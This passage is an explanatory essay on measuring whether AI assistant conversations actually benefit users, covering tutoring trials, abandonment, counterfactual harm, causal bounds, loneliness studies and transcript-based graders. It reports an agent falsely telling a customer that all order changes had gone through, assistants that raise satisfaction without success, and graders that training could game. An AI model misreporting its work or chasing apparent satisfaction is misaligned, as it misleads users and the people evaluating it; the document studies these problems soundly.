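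During practice, all the students could use their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. A second had GPT Tutor, which the researchers, with advice from teachers, had instructed to protect students' learning. Both tools used GPT-4, a model released in 2023. A third group had no AI.

| Group | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
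|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with GPT Base often asked for the solution and copied it. Students with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. The earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the GPT Base students did not notice that they were learning less. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic about their learning. If GPT Base students thanked the assistant, they were probably sincere, even though they were learning less.

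A grader that rewarded an assistant for getting students to correct solutions would rank GPT Tutor above GPT Base, and the exam results support that ranking. It would also rank GPT Base well above no assistant, but students who used GPT Base did worse on the exams than students who had no assistant. Such grades can therefore be useful for comparing two assistants but unreliable for judging whether either one helps.

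A grader could have seen the copying in the transcripts, where a student asked for the answer and then moved on to the next problem. A rubric could include a penalty for an assistant that went along with this. But, as Donabedian argued about standards of care, outcomes have to justify such a penalty, and only the exam measured outcomes. Once researchers have such results, a grader can use them to judge conversations whose outcomes it will never see. How well this works depends on how similar the new students are to the ones studied.

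Some effects appear only long after a lesson ends. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months, comparing those who had started using AI with those who had not yet started. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24% respectively, and the full drop took about two years to emerge.

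These students chose when to start using AI, so those who started early may have differed in ways that also affected their marks. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence that the tool itself can cause harm, but the Chinese data are more useful for showing when effects appear. A developer who contacted students a month after a conversation would have missed much of the effect that Strömberg and colleagues found.

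### When the user stops writing

A developer without follow-up data might look for clues in how a conversation ends. Suppose the woman had never thanked the assistant, and the transcript ended with the letter. It would end there whether she was delighted and copied the letter into an email, found it so stiff that she wrote her own, or stopped because her manager walked past her desk.

A person who searches the web and clicks on nothing may have found only useless results, or may have read the answer, such as a pharmacy's opening hours, on the results page and left satisfied. Li and colleagues called the second case "good abandonment" in 2009. A company that treats clicks as success will count both searches as failures. A chat assistant gives its answer directly in the conversation, so a satisfied user has even less reason to do anything further.

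Researchers who study customer service by text chat call it "silent abandonment" when customers leave without telling anyone. A company can record that a caller hung up before an agent answered, but a chat window may stay open after the customer has gone, and the agent may keep waiting for a reply. The record can look much like that of a customer who got what she needed and left without saying so.

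Earlier messages sometimes make one explanation for a user's silence more likely. A user who gets a conversion from ounces to grams and goes quiet has probably finished, but one who asks the same question three times in different words, adds "no, that's not what I meant" and then goes quiet has probably given up. The resignation letter case is less clear, as are many conversations about people's lives. A grader that treats every silence as contentment will overrate assistants that drive people away, while one that treats every silence as failure will favour assistants that keep people talking, for example by ending each reply with another question.

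A goodbye is also hard to interpret, because a grader can hardly tell from it alone whether the user was being polite, affectionate or distressed. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues gave participants the option of saying goodbye to the assistant, which took extra time, and 44% did. They reported more sadness at the end of conversations than the other participants did (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100). Goodbyes were also common among people who had used the coldest version, 15.8% of whom felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

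In the UK trial, the conversation lasted 20 minutes because the researchers had set that length. You can learn almost nothing about the user from such an ending, but a grader that didn't know about the time limit might still draw conclusions from it.

### When the user comes back

If the woman returns three weeks later and writes "I handed it in and it worked", the transcript contains evidence that she understood the letter well enough to use it, that she did use it, and that she is content with the result so far. This is much better evidence than her thanks, which she wrote before she had done anything. A specific report such as "HR agreed to pay me until June" is better still, because "it worked" could mean only that her manager accepted the letter.

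Her message is still her own account, and it covers only three weeks. The Turkish students would have said their sessions went well. People in the UK trial who followed suggestions about their hobbies also tended to say the advice made them feel better. She can report that she resigned and feels relieved, but she can't tell whether the conversation is the reason.

If a user opens a new conversation to say that a letter drafted in an earlier one worked, the grader needs to see both conversations together. A grader that reads them separately can't connect the result to the letter.

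The larger difficulty is that people who come back differ from people who don't. Suppose 1,000 users receive the same advice, and it works for 600 of them. Let s be the share for whom it works, r₁ the share of those users who come back to report, and r₀ the share of the others who do. Among the reports, the proportion of successes is:

s·r₁ / [s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀]

This equals s only if both groups are equally likely to come back. Suppose the advice worked for 600 of 1,000 users. If people mostly return when something has gone wrong, perhaps 5% of the successes and 20% of the failures write again. The developer then sees 30 successes and 80 failures, an apparent success rate of 27%. If disappointed users mostly switch to another assistant, perhaps 10% of the successes and 2% of the failures write again. The developer then sees 60 successes and 8 failures, an apparent success rate of 88%.

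Reading more of these reports doesn't help, because they leave out the people who didn't return. A person whose problem is solved has less to ask about, and one who lost her job after taking the advice may not want to see the assistant again. Kirk and colleagues' study suggests that returning for another chat is not a sign of benefit either, since people in it grew more attached to an assistant while liking it less and less.

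Researchers deal with this by choosing whom to ask before they know how anyone fared, and then trying hard to get a reply from each person. Luettgau and colleagues paid participants at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 an hour for the follow-up. A developer could contact a random sample of users, with their consent, and offer them something for their time.

The response rate matters more than the number of replies. In the UK trial, 75.6% of the people who received advice and answered said they had followed it, and about 5% of participants didn't answer. The true figure is therefore between about 72%, if none of the missing people followed the advice, and about 77%, if all of them did. If only 5% had answered and 75.6% of them had said they followed the advice, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 4% to 99%.

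## What would have happened without the conversation

Even if the woman truthfully reports in the spring that her life has improved, a developer can't say how much the conversation helped, because that depends on how she would be doing without it.

### Better off than otherwise

The view that benefit is a comparison of this kind is called the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson, who criticises it, describes it as probably the most widely held account of harm and benefit. Under the definition in Hanna's *Harm* (2015), an event is overall harmful to someone if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. The closest possible world is the one most like ours except that the event doesn't occur. Likewise, an event is overall beneficial to someone if and only if she is worse off in that world than she is as a result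 of the event.

The main difficulty arises when someone else would have helped. Suppose the woman's sister, an employment lawyer, had offered to write an equally good letter that evening. Without the conversation, the woman would have handed in her sister's letter and her life would have gone the same way. The account therefore implies that the assistant didn't benefit her, even though it wrote the letter she used.

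Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem and usually discuss it in terms of harm. If a thief steals a user's bag a minute before a second thief would have taken it, the first thief leaves her no worse off than she would have been, yet he seems to have harmed her. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) responds to this objection and four others. Another of the five is that the account blurs the line between harming someone and failing to benefit her. If the assistant refuses to write a letter that would have helped the user, she is worse off than she would have been without the refusal, so the account counts the refusal as a harm.

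A later article, also called *Harm*, reports that the philosopher Ben Bradley thinks the account is the most plausible available but considers these two problems fatal. Hanna defends the account against both, but the later article argues that his defence fails and that the problems have the same cause.

Some philosophers respond by changing what the event is compared with. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* argues that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for a person, and that only some of the possible acts are relevant to answering them. In the woman's case, the question might be which of the assistant's possible replies would serve her best, which would make her sister's offer irrelevant. One could also say that benefit is always relative to a stated alternative, so the conversation benefited her compared with having no help but not compared with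 asking her sister. Carlson argues that this second approach does not fix the account, because its verdicts still can't guide decisions in the way that judgments of harm and benefit should.

An invented example shows how the verdicts can mislead a developer. Suppose the assistant could help the woman negotiate a paid exit (worth 6 to her), write the letter (worth 5), or send a list of job sites (worth 2). If it would otherwise have helped her negotiate, writing the letter leaves her 1 worse off and counts as a harm. If it would otherwise have crashed (worth 0), sending the list counts as a benefit of 2. An assistant trained on those two numbers would learn to send the list, although the letter is worth 3 more to her. The developer can avoid this by comparing every reply with the same alternative, such as no conversation.

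The sister's offer is less of a problem for a developer than for a philosopher. A developer can judge whether the assistant did useful work by reading the letter, regardless of the offer. If the question is whether the assistant improves people's lives, the developer can accept that it added nothing here, because the woman would have had her letter anyway.

### Two outcomes, one of them observed

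Statisticians express the same comparison with two "potential outcomes" for each person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the notation, which he credits largely to the statistician Donald Rubin. Let u be a user, t the conversation and c the alternative, which here is no conversation. Y_t(u) is how the user fares if she has the conversation, and Y_c(u) is how she fares if she doesn't. The effect of the conversation on her is:

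Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

The woman had the conversation, so a researcher can observe at most Y_t(u). Holland calls the impossibility of observing both outcomes for the same person the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". One of his examples is a child who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme. Her year-end test score shows how she did on that programme, but nobody can observe the score she would have earned that year on the standard one.

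A light switch seems to be an exception. If I flick it and the light comes on, I am confident that the light would otherwise have stayed off. Holland points out that this confidence depends on assuming the light does not change by itself. If it had been going on and off all evening without anyone touching the switch, I would learn very little from one flick.

Assumptions of this kind get around the problem in some conversations. Suppose a programmer pastes in a test that has failed every time she has run it, applies the assistant's fix, and reports that the test now passes. Broken code rarely starts working on its own, so the fix almost certainly made the test pass, though she might have found it herself ten minutes later. The assumptions don't suit the woman's decision about resigning, because she can't resign, see how it goes, and then go back to the same day and stay.

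The other way is to estimate the average effect, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), which doesn't reveal any single person's effect. Researchers randomly assign some people to have the conversation and others to go without it, so that the two groups are alike on average, and then subtract the second group's average outcome from the first's.

Researchers can give the same exam or loneliness questionnaire to people who had the conversation and people who didn't, but they can't compare the two groups' transcript scores, because the second group has no transcripts. To estimate benefit from a transcript, a grader has to guess both how the user will fare and how she would have fared without the conversation. The transcript hints at the latter only if the user happens to mention something relevant, such as "my sister offered to write it".

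If a developer only wants to choose between two replies to the same user, the second guess is unnecessary. Let Y_a and Y_b be her outcomes after replies a and b. The difference between the two benefits is:

(Y_a − Y_c) − (Y_b − Y_c) = Y_a − Y_b

When a grader compares two replies to the same user, her outcome without the conversation is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The grader still has to predict which reply would serve her better, but it doesn't have to know about the sister's offer unless that offer affects the two replies differently.

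Users differ in how well they would have done without the conversation, so a grader cannot tell which conversation helped more just by comparing how well the users seem to be doing at the end. Scoring conversations this way favours those with people who would have managed well alone. A conversation with a user who arrives with a nearly finished plan will score higher than one with a user who arrives in despair and leaves with a first step, even if the second user gained more.

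### How many users were helped

Suppose that in a randomized trial, 60% of people with the assistant solve their problem, compared with 50% of people without it. The average effect is 10 percentage points, but this doesn't show that the assistant helped exactly 10% of users.

People fall into four groups, depending on whether they would solve the problem with the assistant and whether they would solve it without. The trial shows only that 60% would solve it with the assistant and 50% would solve it without. Many combinations of group sizes fit those percentages, and the table gives the two extremes for 100 people.

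| Would solve the problem | Fewest people helped | Most people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the assistant | 10 | 50 |
| Only without the assistant | 0 | 40 |
| Either way | 50 | 10 |
| Neither way | 40 | 0 |

In the first extreme, the assistant helps 10 people and harms no one. In the second, it helps 50 people and prevents 40 from solving a problem they would have solved alone. The trial would give the same result in both cases, however many people took part.

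Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, give general formulas for these limits. Let p be the share who succeed with the assistant and q the share who succeed without it. The share of people who would succeed only with the assistant lies between:

max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q)

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, this share is between 10% and 50%. Tian and Pearl call it the probability of necessity and sufficiency.

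A developer looking at a success may instead want to know how likely this user would have been to fail without the assistant. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity. Its limits are the earlier ones divided by p, since the question now concerns only people who succeeded with the assistant. Of the 60 who did, between 10 and 50 needed it, so the probability lies between 17% and 83%. Even with a perfect trial and a truthful report of success, the developer can't say whether this user probably needed the assistant.

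Courts face the same question when someone claims that an exposure caused her illness. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required the illness to be more than twice as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. Above that ratio, the lower limit on the probability that the exposure was necessary exceeds 50%. By that standard, if 60% of users succeed with the assistant, a developer could attribute a typical success to the conversation only if fewer than 30% would succeed without it.

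If the assistant never makes anyone worse off, the second row of the table must be zero, and the ranges shrink to single values, 10% and 17%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It would be risky to make for assistants, because an assistant can talk someone out of a good plan.

Data on how people fare when they can choose whether to use the assistant can test the assumption that it harms no one. Suppose 70% of people solve their problem when they can choose, but only 50% would if nobody had the assistant. Then at least 20% succeed when free to choose but would fail without the assistant. These people must be users, because removing the assistant makes no difference to people who weren't using it. Similarly, if only 60% would succeed when everyone had to use the assistant, then at least 10% succeed without it but would fail with it. The assistant therefore helps between 20% and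 50% of people and harms at least 10%.

Text can also narrow the range if users write it before researchers decide who gets an answer. Suppose half of users open by saying they are stuck, and the other half by saying they have a plan and want a second opinion. The assistant raises the success rate from 20% to 80% among people who are stuck, but lowers it from 80% to 40% among people with a plan. Overall, 60% still succeed with the assistant and 50% without it. Applying the formulas to each half separately shows that the assistant helped between 30% and 50% of everyone and harmed at least 20%. This calculation requires both the opening messages and the success rates of people who wrote similar messages but got no answer.

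More detail of this kind would narrow the range further, and researchers are still working on ways to do this. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that data generally don't determine a single value, because the probabilities depend on two outcomes that nobody can observe together.

### Compared with what

Without the conversation, the woman might have asked her sister, searched the web, written the letter herself or gone to bed. In Holland's framework, an effect is relative to a specified alternative, so the size of the conversation's effect can depend on which of these it is compared with. Research on loneliness shows how much the choice of alternative matters.

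In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot built on a version of GPT-3, talking to another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to the chatbot after the researchers told them it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after.

| Activity | Before | After | Change |
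|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

People who talked to the chatbot became 6.8 points less lonely. The gain is 11.7 points compared with people who sat alone doing nothing, because they became lonelier. It is 3.7 points compared with YouTube and about zero compared with talking to a stranger. The chatbot conversations are the same in every comparison, so a grader that read them would give the same scores whichever comparison the developer had in mind.

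The individual figures are imprecise because the groups were small and started at different levels of loneliness. Each group had between 32 and 58 people after the researchers excluded many participants, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question. Fifteen minutes is also very short. In another study, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a companion chatbot daily for a week and again found that loneliness fell.

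In a two-week trial reported in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things each day: text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a one-sentence journal entry. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups.

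UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a press release from the researchers' university, reports that students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a grader with a rubric for empathy would probably have preferred Sam's messages, even though students who texted with a human gained more. Students were more likely to return support to a human partner than to Sam, and the lead author suspects that giving support may matter as much as receiving it.

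The human pairs also met in person, according to Metko's summary of the trial for a science newsletter, so part of the human partners' advantage may not have come from texting. The trial's senior author adds that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as elderly people who live alone.

In the largest of these trials, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked a random half of a group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*) gives the number of participants as 12,365 and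 reports that the AI group rated their AI conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group rated theirs.

People in this trial talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, and the effect may differ for people who choose to. The control group was also free to use AI, so the trial compares more use with less. The effects could be modest. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the trial's advance plan, calculated that 8,000 participants would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which is far too small to notice in any one person.

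The plan also explains how conversations might do harm without seeming unpleasant. They might encourage people to brood on their problems, or replace time with friends. A grader might notice brooding in the text, but could hardly tell that a user had stayed in to talk to the assistant when she would otherwise have gone out to dinner.

The trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app with an AI chatbot, had a more favourable result. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the app to some of 486 students at three American institutions and put the rest on a waiting list. Over six weeks, students with the app gained more in positive mood, resilience and sense of belonging than those on the waiting list. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ detectably between the groups.

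Two of the measures show why a comparison group is necessary. Loneliness fell in both groups, probably because students were settling in over the term, and it fell somewhat faster among those with the app. Someone who followed only the app's users would have credited the app with the whole fall. They would also have concluded that the app did nothing for mindfulness, which stayed level among its users but declined among students on the waiting list. A student whose mindfulness stays level has no change to report to the chatbot, so her transcripts would not show this benefit even if they covered all six weeks.

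The gains were small, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. Students who receive an app may feel better because someone has offered them support, or because they expect to. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out without giving the comparison group another activity. Flourish also encourages users to meet people and keep journals, so the chatbot may not explain all of the gains. Two of the authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third, De Freitas, holds shares in it.

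These trials therefore don't settle whether talking to an AI reduces loneliness. They used different comparisons, chatbots, participants and lengths of time. The UK advice trial used another comparison, a chat with the same assistant about hobbies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. All of them used a chatbot, so the study can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show whether any kind was better than not using one.

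None of the trials tested how a grader would have scored the conversations. Fréget and colleagues never saw the conversations, so nobody could grade them. To test whether grades track benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different assistants or to none, measure how everyone fared, and grade the conversations. They could then check whether the assistants with higher average grades also produced larger gains over the group without an assistant. They could not check the grade for a single conversation this way, because they cannot observe the benefit to a single person.

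### Estimating the alternative from text

Programming is a more promising case for a grader because a coding session leaves a definite product. A grader can read what the assistant produced and estimate how long a person would have needed to make it alone. In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an attempt to do this with 5,305 transcripts from January, in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

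The method has three steps. GPT-4o first shortened each transcript by summarising the assistant's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the successful parts of the work. Finally, METR divided this by the time the person had actually spent, which it estimated by counting ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. The result is a time savings factor:

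time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR treats these as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the people became, and expects the true figures to be substantially lower.

The ratio of the time a task would take without AI to the time it took with AI measures time saved only if the person would have done the same work without AI. Suppose an engineer spends an hour with the assistant making a chart that would have taken her ten hours alone. The ratio is 10, but she would never have spent ten hours on the chart. If it is worth two hours of her time, she has gained one hour rather than nine. METR checked eight code contributions by one staff member and found that about three and a half of them were work the person wouldn't have done without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated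 time without AI. In an internal survey that METR cites, Anthropic's staff said the same of 27% of their work with Claude.

People also use the assistant mainly for tasks where they expect it to help, so the speedup factor leaves out the rest of the working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes four times faster for four hours and spends the other four in meetings. Her day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so she is 2.5 times faster overall.

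The grader also makes mistakes. It is instructed to treat a task as successful if the user moves to a new topic without complaint, and METR found that it tended to do the same when the user quit. It graded each session separately, so it could count the same work twice if someone abandoned one session and started again in another. Its estimates assumed a generic experienced engineer, but staff usually work on things they specialise in and would have finished sooner.

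METR compared the grader's estimates with 34 made by staff. The two were usually within a factor of two or three of each other, with the grader's mostly higher, and their correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. This agreement is encouraging, but nobody repeated the 34 tasks without AI, so the staff estimates are also guesses about what would have happened without it. METR can use them to check whether the grader's estimates match its staff's, but not to detect an error that both share.

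Anthropic had earlier used the same ratio to estimate productivity gains from conversations with Claude. According to METR, Anthropic reported a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates on software tasks from a work-tracking system, compared with 0.67 for people. METR's higher figure comes from only 34 tasks, which were different from Anthropic's, so it doesn't show that METR's grader was better.

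Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to finished code instead of transcripts. It used three models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each of 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. The share of these days with more than 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

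On days when the estimate exceeded 24 hours of work, the engineers would certainly have produced something else without AI. Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on time saved because engineers without AI "would build less or build differently". The figures estimate how long it would take to reproduce a piece of code, but they don't show what the engineer would have done without AI or how much worse off she would have been.

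The three models agreed almost perfectly about which changes would take longer, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but they agreed less about how long each would take. For the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. On a sample of 20 changes, letting the models reason for longer changed the typical estimate by only about 10%, and also giving them the full code and tools for reading it didn't change it further. These estimates may therefore be good enough to rank tasks by size, and to follow a trend if the models' errors stay constant, but they don't establish how many hours were saved.

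A grader could estimate how long the woman would have taken to write her resignation letter in the same way. Perhaps the assistant saved her 40 minutes. It matters far more to her whether she would have written the letter at all, and what her life would then have been like. Nothing produced in the transcript helps a grader work that out.

### Users' own estimates

Users sometimes volunteer a comparison, such as "this saved me hours" or "I'd never have managed this alone". They know more than the grader about their own abilities and alternatives, but they haven't seen what would have happened without the conversation either.

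A trial that METR ran in early 2025 showed how far off people can be about how much AI helped them. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and for each task METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) reports a measured slowdown of 19%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. A grader that relied on the developers' own estimates would have concluded that AI sped them up when it had slowed them down.

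That result came from tests of AI tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. METR nevertheless thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, partly because of what participants told it.

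People can also underestimate what a conversation does for them. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, participants expected to score 43.6 out of 100 for feeling lonely and disconnected after talking to the chatbot, but afterwards they reported 34.5. A developer therefore can't correct for users' errors by lowering all their estimates of the benefit.

METR considers its second trial an unreliable measure of the size of the effect, because developers have become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off more. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI is likely to help most with these tasks, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, so there is no record of how long those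 tasks would have taken.

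## How graders guess from surface cues, and what training on the guess does

A grader has to score the resignation conversation from a transcript that doesn't mention the woman's savings, the written warning, what she did with the letter, or how she would have fared without it. The transcript does include her message "thank you, this is just what I needed", so the grader can easily produce a score by judging how pleased she seems and recording that as how much she benefited.

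People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. A grader asked whether the user benefited might instead assess whether the assistant sounded kind, whether the user said thank you, or whether the conversation ended neatly, and the score doesn't show which question the grader answered. Sometimes a developer writes the substitution into the instructions, as METR did when it told its grader to count a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint.

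Using satisfaction as a stand-in for success takes two inferences. The grader has to work out from the text how satisfied the user is, and then assume that satisfied users got what they came for. (Success here means only that the task got done, which is less than benefit.) Errors in the two steps compound. If the grade carries information about success only through satisfaction, and the relationships are linear, then:

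corr(grade, success) = corr(grade, satisfaction) × corr(satisfaction, success)

If the two correlations on the right-hand side are 0.4 and 0.5, the grade's correlation with success is only 0.2. A grader can do better by looking for direct evidence of success, such as a test result in the transcript.

### From text to satisfaction

People know best how satisfied they are with a conversation they have just had, so their own ratings are a good test of a grader's guess. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) had 13 professional annotators hold 223 conversations with assistants about Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and then rate their satisfaction with each one from 1 to 4.

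The grader was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. When it answered the same question directly from the transcript, its scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.14. Giving every conversation the average score would have produced smaller errors. Some annotators rate more generously than others, and adjusting the scores to each annotator's habits raised the correlation to 0.21.

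Predictions improved when the researchers also asked GPT-3.5 eight narrower questions about each conversation, such as whether the assistant sounded natural, cited suitable sources and avoided repeating itself. They trained a small neural network on 741 human ratings of simulated conversations to combine all nine answers into a prediction of each annotator's rating. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the ratings of the real conversations.

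When the network also received the annotators' own answers to the eight narrower questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. Satisfaction was therefore fairly predictable from these features, but GPT-3.5 often misjudged them. Its answers about repetition, conciseness and efficiency barely correlated with the annotators' answers (0.03 to 0.06). A stronger model would probably read the conversations better.

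Hashemi and colleagues also report that their method explains about three quarters of the variation in ratings. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.35, which would normally correspond to about 12%, so the correlation is safer to rely on.

One of the eight questions was whether the assistant had provided citations. Leaving it out cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08, a larger drop than for any other question. The annotators may have had good reasons to like citations, but an assistant can add them without making its answers more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that a grader that depends on citations could become less reliable once developers train assistants to score well on it.

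Satisfaction also depends on the person. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 replies from Chinese-language conversations in which 90 people, many of them students, planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study. The users rated each reply from 1 to 5. Scores from graders with no information about the user's past ratings correlated with the user ratings at 0.13 to 0.21. The correlation was 0.36 for a grader that also received a summary of how the same user had rated other conversations.

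A much cruder method, which reused the person's rating of a similar earlier reply, reached 0.33, so much of the improvement probably came from knowing how that person tends to rate. The graders in this comparison all used a small model, Qwen3-8B. With the same kind of summary, GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, so a stronger model helped somewhat. But this approach requires past ratings from each user, and many users never rate anything.

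OpenAI used a simpler method on ordinary conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), in which a model labelled interactions good, bad or unknown. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* says the model inferred the label from what the user wrote next. By mid-2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Conversations for self-expression had the best ratio of good to bad, at 7 to 1, while multimedia and technical help had the worst.

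The classifier seems to track satisfaction to some extent. According to a passage from the study quoted in National Review, messages asking for information or advice did better on both the classifier and users' direct feedback. But the method relies on the user's next message, so it can't show whether a user who left after the last reply was pleased or fed up.

The difference between self-expression and technical help is also hard to interpret. A programmer may find out within a minute that a fix doesn't work and come back to complain. Someone who has been talking about her loneliness has no such test and may not know for weeks whether talking helped. The 7 to 1 ratio could mean that self-expression conversations go better, or just that their failures take longer to show. Kirk and colleagues' participants enjoyed the warmer assistants more but were no better off after a month.

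### From satisfaction to success

Customer service is a good place to test the second inference, because a program can check whether the assistant did what the customer asked. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested 25 AI agents, which are assistants that can act through software tools. The agents used models from six companies at different settings. They handled requests to a shop and an airline, such as changing an order or rebooking a flight, producing about 3,700 transcripts.

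Another language model played the customers. After each conversation, a program checked whether the database was in the state the task required. For some shop tasks, a language model also checked part of the result, but this rarely changed the verdict.

In a separate check of satisfaction, three people read 150 transcripts without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. They saw the messages between the customer and the agent, but not the tool calls, which are the commands the agent sent to the database. They rated each conversation for satisfaction from 1 to 7, and 40 scored at least 5. The agent had failed in 23 of those 40 (57.5%) and in 57.3% of all 150, so it was no more likely to have succeeded in the conversations the readers found satisfying than in the full set.

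In one conversation, a customer asks the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple v-neck. The agent reports that both changes have gone through, and the customer ends the conversation. The readers gave the conversation 5.5, but one of the pending orders had not changed. In another, an airline customer writes "That's everything I needed. Thank you so much!" after the agent makes the wrong booking.

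Some features of the test may have weakened the link between satisfaction and success. The instructions told readers to rate the feeling of being served and warned them that an agent could feel great without solving the problem. The sample also included agents that the researchers had deliberately impaired. With only 40 conversations, the true failure rate among satisfying conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, so the test could have missed a modest link. But the readers did no better when they rated how helpful the agent seemed, since 63.3% of the conversations they rated highly for helpfulness had failed.

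Two model graders came close to the readers' satisfaction ratings, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. The graders in the previous two studies matched users' own ratings much less closely. The models here were stronger, which probably explains part of the difference. The readers were also outsiders working from a transcript, like the graders, whereas the annotators and the people planning trips rated conversations they had taken part in. A developer who checks a grader only against outside readers may therefore overestimate how well it predicts what users think.

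Bodhwani and colleagues also compared two kinds of grader on the full set of transcripts. One played an ordinary shopper, saw only the visible messages, and rated how the conversation felt. The other played a supervisor deciding whether the agent was fit for release. It also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and was told to judge whether the agent had followed company policy and completed the task.

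| Who rated the conversation | What they saw | Failures among conversations rated satisfactory | Failures among all conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three human readers | Visible messages | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Grader as shopper | Visible messages | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Grader as supervisor | Messages, tool calls and goal | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Given a random successful conversation and a random failed one, the supervisor would score the success higher about 73% of the time, while the shopper would do no better than chance.

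The supervisor had more evidence than the shopper and also answered a different question, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each difference. A shopper told to judge whether the task was done might have noticed some failures from the visible messages alone, and a supervisor told to rate pleasantness might have ignored the tool calls.

The supervisor still made many mistakes. It gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, even though it could see the agent's commands. Among the 150 transcripts that the people had read, 47.6% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150. This is a smaller improvement than on the full set.

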